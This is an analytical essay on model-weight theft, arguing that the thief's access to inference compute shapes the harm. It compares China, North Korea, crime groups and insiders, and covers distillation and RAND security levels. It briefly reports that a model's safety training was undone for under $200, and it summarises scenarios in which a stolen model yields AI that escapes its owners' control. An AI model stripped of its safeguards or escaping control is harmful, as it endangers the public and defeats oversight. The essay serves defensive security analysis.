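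The weights of less valuable models have sometimes been easy to access. In 2024, Wiz researchers showed they could break into three AI platforms and reach millions of confidential items, including customers' models, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that the next year they found leaked credentials that gave access to about a thousand private models at another company. Yet Google and Wiz describe a trade in keys and accounts. Criminals don't seem to have much use for an ordinary company's model, although Google's September report mentions spies and data thieves who target such models. This is weak evidence of how criminals would treat the weights of a frontier model.

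Criminals probably also prefer stolen API keys to stolen weights largely because keys are more convenient. A key gives access to the developer's chips, serving software and latest models, and its user needs no engineers. Most criminals would choose it over a file of several terabytes even if chips were free. We therefore can't infer from the popularity of stolen keys how much the cost of inference affects the choice. Stolen keys may also seem more popular than they are, because owners notice the bills, whereas copying a file doesn't produce one.

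Stolen access weakens the assumption that a small group can use only as much inference as it can pay for. The stolen keys that supplied Jet Night cost one victim nearly $1 million, about the total budget RAND assigns to a criminal syndicate. For fraud or mass scanning, which take many short requests, stolen access can be worth far more to a gang than weights it would have to run on its own chips. It is less useful for a long, secret project, because the provider can see the requests and the owner can cancel the key at any time. Help Net Security reports that Jet Night announced several outages, probably because keys had been cancelled.

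A group that stole a frontier model could also try to run it on hijacked servers, but the owner of a server that rents for $76 an hour is likely to notice someone else using it.

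## What states gain

A government with its own data centres can run a stolen model on chips that no outsider can monitor or switch off. It can run thousands of copies at once, let each one reason for days, and train the model further for its own purposes. Few governments have enough chips to do this, though, and China, which has the second-largest stock, already has good models of its own.

### What a compute fleet adds

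An intelligence agency sorting intercepted messages needs to process a great many of them, with very little analysis of each. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its own service, 75 servers could process a billion 200-token messages in a day and generate 55 tokens of notes on each. But free models can probably sort messages nearly as well as the best closed ones, so frontier weights would add little here.

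Hacking gives a state more reason to want the best weights. With the same token budget, some models completed AISI's simulated network attack and others never did. A state may want lasting access to hundreds of organisations, or a stock of unknown software flaws to keep for a war. It could set separate copies of the model to work on each target. Secrecy also matters more to a state than to a gang. A spy agency that used a paid service would show an American company which networks interested it.

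A state can also get more from a model's long reasoning about weapons than a terrorist can, because it has laboratories and trained scientists to test the model's suggestions and give it the results. But those scientists already know much of the material, and a weapons programme may depend more on equipment than on advice. It is uncertain how much a frontier model would speed up such a programme.

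Toner (2026) points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that whoever steals a model can modify it and build on it. An agency could train its copy on classified reports or its own hacking tools, which it would never upload to a foreign company's service. It could also use the large model to train a smaller one that costs less to run.

Stolen weights are more useful to a state for secret work than for AI sold openly, because the developer might recognise its model once it was on sale, and the discovery would be embarrassing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to make use of AI and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as human experts in most fields. If Chan (2026) is right, Beijing mainly wants AI that many people and companies use, and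 a stolen model suits that goal badly.

### China's chips

Researchers compare fleets of AI chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for inference, so it is only a rough guide to how many tokens a fleet can generate.

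Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Together these figures suggest about 12 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1.7 million in China.

Epoch AI also estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts this at roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, though that number is uncertain too. For May 2025, Epoch AI put China's share of the performance of the world's chip clusters at 15%. The 15% and the 10% measure different things, so they don't show that China's share fell.

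China's own production of AI chips is small. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, fewer than customers wanted. In remarks to investors that leaked in July, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, while the company could supply just 16,000, about 2% of the year's output, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

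Independent estimates agree that China's shortage of AI chips will last. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI gets the 2028 figure by multiplying two gaps. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei that year and to get 9 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's.

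American chips could have filled much of the gap, but few arrived in 2026. Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked for licences to sell more than 3.4 million H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, and by 11 May US officials had approved 879,868, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

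James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that deliveries of H200s to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed older chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so admitting those 600,000 chips would enlarge a fleet of 2 million H100-equivalents by 30%.

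Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this, and Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The rule matters less for a stolen model, because a government would hardly want to put the secret weights on machines a foreign company controls.

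A stolen American model would also need adapting before it ran well on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. This would probably delay China's use of the model rather than prevent it. Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before the release of its V4 model, which has up to a trillion weights, and Huawei's systems could run V4 from the day it was released. China could also run the stolen model on the Nvidia chips it already has.

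### Russia, Iran and North Korea

If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China 10%, all other countries share the remaining 18%. Banerjee thinks Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. How many AI chips Iran and North Korea have is largely unknown, but Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot legally buy from Nvidia. Huawei is also unlikely to supply them on a large scale. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has ruled out large exports because demand in China exceeds supply, though a few countries with urgent needs may get limited amounts, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

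A small fleet of chips could still be useful. The lowest alleged figure for North Korea's yearly spending on cyber operations is $400 million. With a tenth of that, North Korea could rent about 480 B200s for a year at late November prices, if its front companies could find a willing provider. That is roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, a tiny fraction of what China has but far more than a gang's single server.

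### How many copies a fleet can run

Each running copy of the model that works on its own task is an agent, and batching lets many agents share the same chips. The number that a fleet can run at once is

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

DeepSeek's figures imply a little over 1,000 output tokens per second per chip, including the time spent processing the input. Frontier models are probably larger, so the table assumes 500 tokens per second per H100-equivalent. It also assumes that each agent uses 50 tokens per second, so one H100-equivalent runs ten agents, and it counts a Huawei 950 chip as half an H100.

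The last column assumes 100 times as much inference per task, with the same time to finish. Each agent then needs 5,000 tokens per second, which in practice means running many attempts in parallel.

| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Agents at once | Agents with 100 times the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that North Korea might rent for $40 million a year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Huawei chips offered to DeepSeek | 8,000 | 80,000 | 800 |
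| Huawei chips that Liang wanted | 100,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| All of China's | 2 million | 20 million | 200,000 |
| All of the United States' | 12 million | 120 million | 1.2 million |

The assumed 500 tokens per second per chip can be roughly checked against a claim by Huawei, which put China's inference at about 500 trillion tokens a day in September, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If the split between tokens read and written matches DeepSeek's, about 108 trillion of those are written. Spread over 2 million H100-equivalents, that is about 625 per second for each. The two figures are close partly by luck, since many of the tokens come from smaller models, some of the chips are used for training and the fleet has grown since 2025. A model several times larger than DeepSeek's could make every number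 in the table several times smaller.

Anthropic reports that it runs roughly 30,000 agents at once on its main internal platform. On the table's assumptions, that takes 3,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.15% of China's fleet. Even the chips that Huawei offered to DeepSeek would be enough. If each agent needed 100 times as much inference, the same number would take 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of the fleet. So a Chinese agency with stolen weights could easily match Anthropic's number of agents if ordinary inference budgets were enough, but only at great expense if they weren't. Anthropic's count doesn't show how many tokens its agents use, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

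Liang's figures also show that a theft is worth most to states with enough chips to run a frontier model but too few to train one. By his account, DeepSeek would need 200,000 chips to train a frontier model, but with 16,000 it could run 80,000 agents on a stolen one. A theft is worth less to a state that has enough chips to train its own model, or too few to do much with a stolen one.

### Equal weights with unequal fleets

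If each agent needs a hundred times as much inference, both countries can run only a hundredth as many agents, and the United States keeps its sixfold lead. But the lead matters more once both sides are short of chips. With 20 million agents, China could probably run every secret task its agencies thought worthwhile, so the extra 100 million American agents would make little difference. With 200,000, it would have to choose among those tasks, and American companies and agencies could do much of what it left undone.

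Better weights can partly make up for missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given task falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which implies a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 over four months, about the average lead of closed models over open ones. Stealing a model with that lead would be like doubling the thief's chips, at most. The true gain is smaller, since some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips and better serving software, which the thief doesn't get. At that upper limit, China would gain the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, more than five years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. Its capacity would rise from about a twelfth of America's to a sixth on tasks that both countries' models can do.

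These are national totals, and neither government controls every chip in its country. Frontier developers probably don't use most AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the Chinese government took control of a tenth of the country's chips, it would have enough for 2 million agents, or 20,000 with the larger inference budget. But it would have to take the chips from companies that already complain of a shortage, which would slow work on China's own models.

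Even with a sixth of the computing capacity, China might have more than enough chips for espionage, because a spy needs only one way into a network while the defenders have to protect all of it. The shortfall is a greater handicap in AI research, because both sides are working on the same problem and each improvement makes the next one easier.

### An unreleased model that speeds up AI research

Frontier developers increasingly use their own models, some unreleased, to automate their work. According to Toner, many researchers and chief executives believe that AI that speeds up AI research could start a runaway feedback loop. A model that did this might be the most valuable one a state could steal. It would also be the hardest to replace, since no open-weight model would match it yet and nobody could buy access to it.

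Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an internal model which makes AI research go five times as fast. A country that stole it could use it in its own laboratories, and he thinks this would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. That seems too optimistic for the thief, because a model can speed up the thinking and programming but not the experiments, which need chips. If the model makes a share s of the work m times faster, the research as a whole speeds up by

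overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ m)

Suppose m is 5, so that the work a model can speed up goes five times as fast. A developer with plenty of chips might speed up 80% of its work, and its research would then go 2.8 times as fast overall. Researchers in a country with few chips might spend 60% of their time waiting for experiments. Only the other 40% of their work would speed up, so their research would go about 1.5 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but a shortage of chips would reduce the share of work that a model can speed up.

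Running the research model also takes chips. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to use about eight times as much effective compute for its automated research "intern" as DeepSeek has in total. Effective compute counts better software as if it were more chips. If DeepSeek had the weights and used all its compute to run the intern, it could run only about an eighth as much of it as OpenAI planned to, with no compute left for experiments.

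The developer would also still have the model. In the example, the developer makes 2.8 years of ordinary progress in a year. The other country makes one year of progress without the theft and about 1.5 with it, so the theft means the gap grows by about 1.3 years instead of 1.8. The country still falls behind, but more slowly. A state that feared a permanent American lead might still value that highly.

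A state planning to steal model weights would have to decide when to do it. Banerjee expects developers to tighten their security after a theft, so a thief might get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many. The fewer chances a state has, the more reason it has to wait until a developer has a model that greatly speeds up research.

### What weights add for a state that can distil

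Chinese companies may already be using distillation to get part of what stolen weights would give them. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer it had already given, producing data for training models to reason. Anthropic said it had traced accounts to specific researchers. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month.

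The 16 million answers would have cost about $320,000 at $20 per million tokens, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each, which is a guess. That is roughly 3% of the budget RAND gives for a standard operation by a leading state.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses the companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly reduced the time and money they needed to train a frontier model. They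 also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were baseless. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use and said American developers had distilled Chinese models too, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reports. Moonshot declined to comment, according to CNA's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press. The state-run Global Times complained in *China dismisses US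 AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies provided no evidence.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong period. The error doesn't undermine Anthropic's account of activity on its service, but it is a reason to be cautious about the rest of the list.

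It is also unclear how much distillation helped. Toner doubts that it is the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and she points to their own innovation and other kinds of theft. Chips may also be part of the explanation. According to the Indian Express, a study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

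Toner stresses that distillation can't steal a whole model. It provides training data for another model, whose developer still has to do the rest of the work. Stolen weights would give a state the complete model at once, along with everything the provider hides, including the full reasoning and the probabilities behind each token. The state could then distil the model far more thoroughly than paying customers can. But it would have to generate the data on its own chips, while customers who distil through a paid service use the American company's chips.

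Distillation also remains useful for longer, because a state can repeat it with every new model on sale, while a stolen file stays as it was when it was taken. Chinese companies can offer the resulting model openly and design it for Chinese chips. For a country with strong developers, stolen weights from a model already on sale therefore add mainly privacy, a few months' lead and better material for distillation. They add much more if the model is unreleased, or if blocking suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers they receive, as the agencies advise, stops distillation from working.

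### Weights against know-how

A country that trains its own models might prefer the developer's methods to any single set of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. If a developer's unpublished methods are a year ahead of what a rival knows, stealing them is worth about as much as tripling the rival's training compute. With that gain, the 16,000 chips that Huawei offered DeepSeek would do the work of 48,000, which is still less than a quarter of what Liang wanted.

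Stolen know-how helps the thief with each new model it trains, because many methods work across model families and chips. A stolen model is an advantage only until free models catch up. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some know-how more valuable strategically than any single model. They also point out that know-how loses its value when a better method replaces it or others discover it themselves. The advantage can last weeks or years, depending on the method.

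Methods for running models matter most to a state that is short of chips. If stolen serving software let each chip in China generate twice as many tokens, it would add as much inference capacity as another 2 million H100-equivalents. The gain would apply to every model run in the country, including those developed there. But a developer's software may depend heavily on the chips that developer uses, so the gain on Huawei chips could be much smaller.

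Know-how is also easier to take than weights. Toner says that an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence in an internal message, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads to their next employer. Several known thefts were of know-how. In 2023 an intruder broke into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how it develops its technology, and in January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of stealing confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips.

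Banerjee thinks the weights alone reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. If the company had trained the model on its internal documents, however, a thief might get some of its secrets by asking the model. He also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already, so a capable state may get both. North Korea or Iran, without a large fleet of chips for training, would get little from a training recipe, but either could run the model on the few chips it had.

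## How threat models should count the thief's compute

A threat model describes who might attack something, how the attack could succeed and what harm would follow. For stolen weights it works as a chain, with a separate version for each possible thief:

added harm = chance that the theft succeeds × chance that the thief can run the model well enough × harm he then does × share of that harm that wouldn't have happened anyway

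Because the terms multiply, the product is zero if any term is zero. For example, a spy agency with no access to chips does no harm by running the model, however skilled it is. Stealing a model also adds no harm if the gang that steals it could have done the same job with a free one.

A thief needs chips and engineers to run the model well enough to be useful, and usually a way around its safety training. Removing that training costs little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model for less than $200 of compute. Doing the same to a frontier model would cost more, but probably not enough to stop anyone who could afford to run it.

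### What published accounts leave out

In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about attempts to steal their weights and about their defences. He warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters).

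Both warnings move from theft to harm without considering the compute the thief would need. One click may copy the weights, but China would have to run them with about a sixth of America's AI chips, so America's lead would shrink rather than vanish. The warning about non-state groups holds only if such a group could get enough compute to carry out a harmful task. Khanna was trying to get answers from companies, so he had little reason to discuss compute.

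*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly claims that adversaries who stole weights could erase what may be years of technological advantage. That is hard to reconcile with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which puts the best open-weight models only several months behind closed ones. A thief could save years only by stealing an unreleased model far ahead of anything public.

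*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, treats having a model's weights as equivalent to having trained the model, without the cost of training. This leaves out the cost of running the model. The omission matters less for well-resourced thieves such as foreign states, which the paper identifies as the largest risk, because they are the most likely to have chips.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American developer has a model that makes its AI research about ten times as fast. The developer pauses development because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones, which it either loses control of or uses to attack other countries. The scenario doesn't mention the foreign power's chips, although the paper elsewhere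 suggests limiting China's access to compute. If the foreign power had too few chips for experiments, the stolen model would speed up its research by much less than ten times.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says possible attackers on model weights range from amateurs to nation-states. It also reports large gains from extra inference, so the same weights should perform worse for an amateur, who has less compute, than for a nation-state.

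### Chinese theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed published scenario of a theft, accounts for the thief's chips. In it, China steals a model called Agent-2 from a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy around 4% of the file from each, all in less than two hours. Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms.

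By August in the story, China has 10% of the world's AI compute, OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. China's national project has adapted the stolen model and put it to work, but it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

Other figures in the story suggest that experiments are the bigger problem. OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of a later model, Agent-3, and 25% to run experiments. If it has 20% of the world's compute, the copies take 1.2% of the world total and the experiments take 5%. China could run as many copies on about an eighth of its chips, but matching the experiments would take half of them. If each copy needed a hundred times as much inference, even OpenBrain couldn't run 250,000 of them.

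The story also considers whether Russia could use what it steals. Russian spies regularly take algorithmic secrets, but these do Russia little good because it has no major AI project. The passage on terrorists is much less careful. The US government in the story believes that terrorists with the weights of Agent-3-mini, a smaller model, would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much as Agent-3, so terrorists might well be able to run it, but the story doesn't estimate what that would cost.

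| Account | Thief | How the theft works | Compute to run the model | Harm | What would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's letters, as quoted by Reuters | China, or a hostile non-state group | Assumed | Missing | Lost American lead, or danger to humanity | Missing |
| Wasil and colleagues | A foreign power | Probably an insider | Missing | Loss of control, or attacks on other countries | The developer had paused |
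| *AI 2027*, on China | China | Described in detail | 10% of the world total | Faster AI research | No version without the theft |
| *AI 2027*, on terrorists | Terrorists | Assumed | Missing | Possible end of civilisation | Missing |

The last column is the weakest. Both endings of *AI 2027* branch off after the theft, so the story doesn't show how China would have done without it. China is about six months behind before the theft. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China also steals Agent-2, but it starts more than six months behind.

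In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models through distillation. Toner attributes less of that progress to distillation. On both views, China can stay close to the frontier without stealing weights, so stealing a model that is already on sale would help it less than Khanna suggests in his letters.

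### Skill and compute on separate scales

Threat models work better when they rate a thief's skill at stealing and its compute on separate scales. RAND's classes, OC1 to OC5, can serve as the scale for skill, and the number of chips the thief can use, in H100-equivalents, as the scale for compute. Many discussions of stolen weights instead divide thieves into states and small groups, which lumps together countries with very different numbers of chips and confuses the ability to steal weights with the ability to use them.

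| Possible thief | Skill at stealing | Compute to use the model |
|---|---|---|
| China | Probably OC5 in its most important operations | Up to about 2 million H100-equivalents |
| North Korea | Probably OC4 | Largely unknown; about 1,000 H100-equivalents if it spent $40 million a year on rent |
| Crime syndicate | OC3 | About 25 H100-equivalents for a year if it spent $1 million |
| Insider acting alone | OC3, because of his access | One rented server for five and a half days if he spent $10,000 |

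Although the spending figures are assumptions, the gaps in compute are very large. China is two classes above a crime syndicate in skill but has 80,000 times as much compute.

Anthropic calls chips the most important ingredient for developing AI and credits American export controls with holding China back. Anthropic benefits from those controls because it competes with Chinese developers, but independent estimates of China's chips support its point.

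North Korea is close to China in hacking skill but much closer to a gang in its supply of chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents in hacking operations, from scouting a network to removing its data. That is evidence of skill, but not of a large stock of chips. It is a mistake to assume that North Korea could use a stolen model as China would just because both are states.

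Insiders need little hacking skill because they already have access. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes that in 2024 about 0.5% of the roughly 1,000 staff with privileged access at the leading American company were leaking to China, which would be about five people. Dean notes that this is roughly the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project.

An insider's compute depends on whom he works for, so a threat model should count China's chips if he works for China. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published questions for AI developers about how many Chinese nationals they employed and how many of them had privileged access to weights. The questions make sense if the concern is insiders backed by a government, but an employee of any nationality could sell a copy of the weights to a foreign government.

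The two scales can also describe a thief with many chips and little hacking skill, such as a company or a rich government with its own data centres but no first-rate hackers. It would probably fail to steal the weights on its own, but it could get much more use than North Korea out of a copy that someone else had stolen.

### Novices and well-resourced groups

AI developers already distinguish some dangerous abilities by the type of actor they would help. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold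 for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's statement is more useful for judging a theft than most safety tests, because a thief would also have the model without its safeguards. But "well-resourced" can mean money, staff, laboratories or chips, and a thief may have only some of these. A weapons programme, for example, may have excellent laboratories but only one rented server. "Novice" describes only what a person knows, so a rich novice can still pay for a lot of inference.

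Developers could make these categories more useful by publishing the number of tokens a model needed before it showed each dangerous ability. If a model gives no useful help in a test with a million tokens, a thief who can run it for a billion may still get some.

### A small group and a state compared

The invented numbers below show how the chain works and how costly inference affects it. Both examples begin with an attempted theft. Dean counts a company as secure against a class of attacker if it would stop 95% of that class's attempts within two months. In these examples, the small group has a 5% chance of success, as if the developer had only just met that standard against crime syndicates, and the state has a 50% chance.

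The small group has $100,000 for inference and wants to carry out one attack, but it doesn't know how much the inference would cost on the stolen model. Suppose the cost is between $100 and $10 million, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. The group's budget covers three of the five steps, so it has a 60% chance of being able to afford enough inference. If it can, the attack works one time in ten.

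Suppose also that a freely available model could do the same job with ten times as many tokens, at the same price per token. The group could afford that in two of the five steps. So in two-thirds of the cases where the group can afford to run the stolen model, it wouldn't have needed to steal it.

If the attack needs a hundred times as much inference, the range becomes $10,000 to $1 billion. The group can then afford only the lowest step on the stolen model and can't afford the free model at all.

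The state wants faster AI research. As in the earlier example of a country with few chips, its researchers spend 60% of their time waiting for experiments, and 30,000 agents running the stolen model could do the other 40% of the work five times as fast. The agents and the experiments share the same chips. If a share f of the chips runs agents, and these can handle a share c of the work open to them, a year's research takes

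years = 0.6 ÷ (1 − f) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8c)

The state controls a tenth of China's chips, or 200,000 H100-equivalents. With ordinary inference, 30,000 agents need 1.5% of these chips, and the state makes about 1.45 years of progress in a year. If each agent needed a hundred times as much inference, the 30,000 agents would need more chips than the state controls. Each 1% of the chips that the state then moved from experiments to agents would lengthen the research by about 0.6%, because it could run fewer experiments, and shorten it by only about 0.2%, because it could run more agents. On these numbers, the state would do better in that case to leave the stolen model out of its research.

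If the state took over all of China's chips, the agents would need 15% of them, and the state would still make 1.27 years of progress in a year. The table gives both cases as a range.

| | Small group, ordinary inference | Small group, 100 times the inference | State, ordinary inference | State, 100 times the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft succeeds | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Thief can run the model well enough | 60% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
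| Harm if he can | 10% chance of a successful attack | 10% chance of a successful attack | 0.45 to 0.47 years of extra progress per year | 0 to 0.27 years of extra progress per year |
| Share that wouldn't have happened anyway | One-third | All | 80% | 80% |
| Harm the theft adds | 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack | 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack | 9 to 10 weeks of progress per year | 0 to 6 weeks of progress per year |

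More expensive inference cuts the small group's chance of running the model to a third, but the theft adds as much risk as before because the free model has also become too expensive to run. The two effects cancel exactly only because of the numbers I chose.

If no free model could do the job at all, the theft would add a 3 in 1,000 chance with ordinary inference and a 1 in 1,000 chance with costly inference.

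The group's overall chance of an attack falls much further. With ordinary inference and no theft, the group has a 4% chance of succeeding with the free model, which is forty times what the theft adds. If the attack requires a hundred times as much inference, that chance drops to zero. A high inference requirement can therefore protect the public against small groups while doing little to reduce the extra danger from stolen weights.

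For the state, the chance of running the model stays at 100%, but the rise reduces how much it gains. The formula probably exaggerates the loss, since a sensible government would run a few agents on the most valuable problems and leave the rest to people. The formula also covers only research, and a state that gave up on faster research could still use the stolen model to break into foreign networks.

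### When a capable thief passes the weights on

A small group could get the weights from a state that stole them. In the example, the group's own attempt works 5% of the time and a state's works 50% of the time. If one in ten states that stole the weights let a copy reach the group, a state's attempt would be as likely to supply the group as the group's own attempt. Publishing the file would supply every group at once.

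The thieves most likely to sell stolen weights are skilled ones with few chips. China could run a stolen model at scale, so it would lose an advantage by selling it. North Korea couldn't use the model nearly as much, so it would give up less. If the model needs more compute to run, North Korea has a stronger reason to sell, because it can do less with its own chips while a buyer with a large data centre might still pay as much.

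A thief with many chips is more likely to leak the weights unintentionally. To use the model widely, it has to copy the weights to many servers and give more engineers access, and any of those engineers could lose or steal a copy. Dean expected leading Chinese companies to invest little in security before 2026, partly because they published their models anyway. He also forecast that China would tighten its security quickly after stealing American weights, which would make a leak less likely.

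Nobody can reliably recall a copied file. The developer still has the original, so it can't tell from its own servers how many copies exist. Wasil and colleagues write that weights cannot be "unreleased", and that a government might have to coordinate with every actor that holds them.

After a theft, a government can still try to limit the thief's compute by tightening export controls or sabotaging data centres. In *AI 2027*, the United States attempts this against China, but its cyberattacks do no serious damage because China has already isolated its main site. Neither method works well against a group that rents one server for a few days under a false name.

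The stolen file also becomes usable by more people as inference gets cheaper. If the cost of running the same weights falls by two-thirds each year, an attack that costs $900,000 today will cost $100,000 in two years, and the small group in the example could afford it. By then, the stolen copy would add to the danger only if it could still do something that no free model could do and that defenders could not stop.

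## Where to spend on weight security

A developer can't control how many chips a thief owns, but it can decide which thieves to keep out, and the cost of doing so rises steeply with the thief's skill. Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is a list of minimum measures meant to stop the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Whom it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern cloud services, access controls and standard security products |
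| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Industry best practice without gaps, and copies of the weights on only a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Critical limits built into hardware; four independent layers |
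| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for all weights not serving customers; eight independent layers |

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed mainly over details about SL3. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. If either group is right, a developer that pays for SL5 wastes much of that money.

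### From SL3 to SL5

At SL4, a developer needs specialised hardware at the points that matter most, because it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware there. This may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels do.

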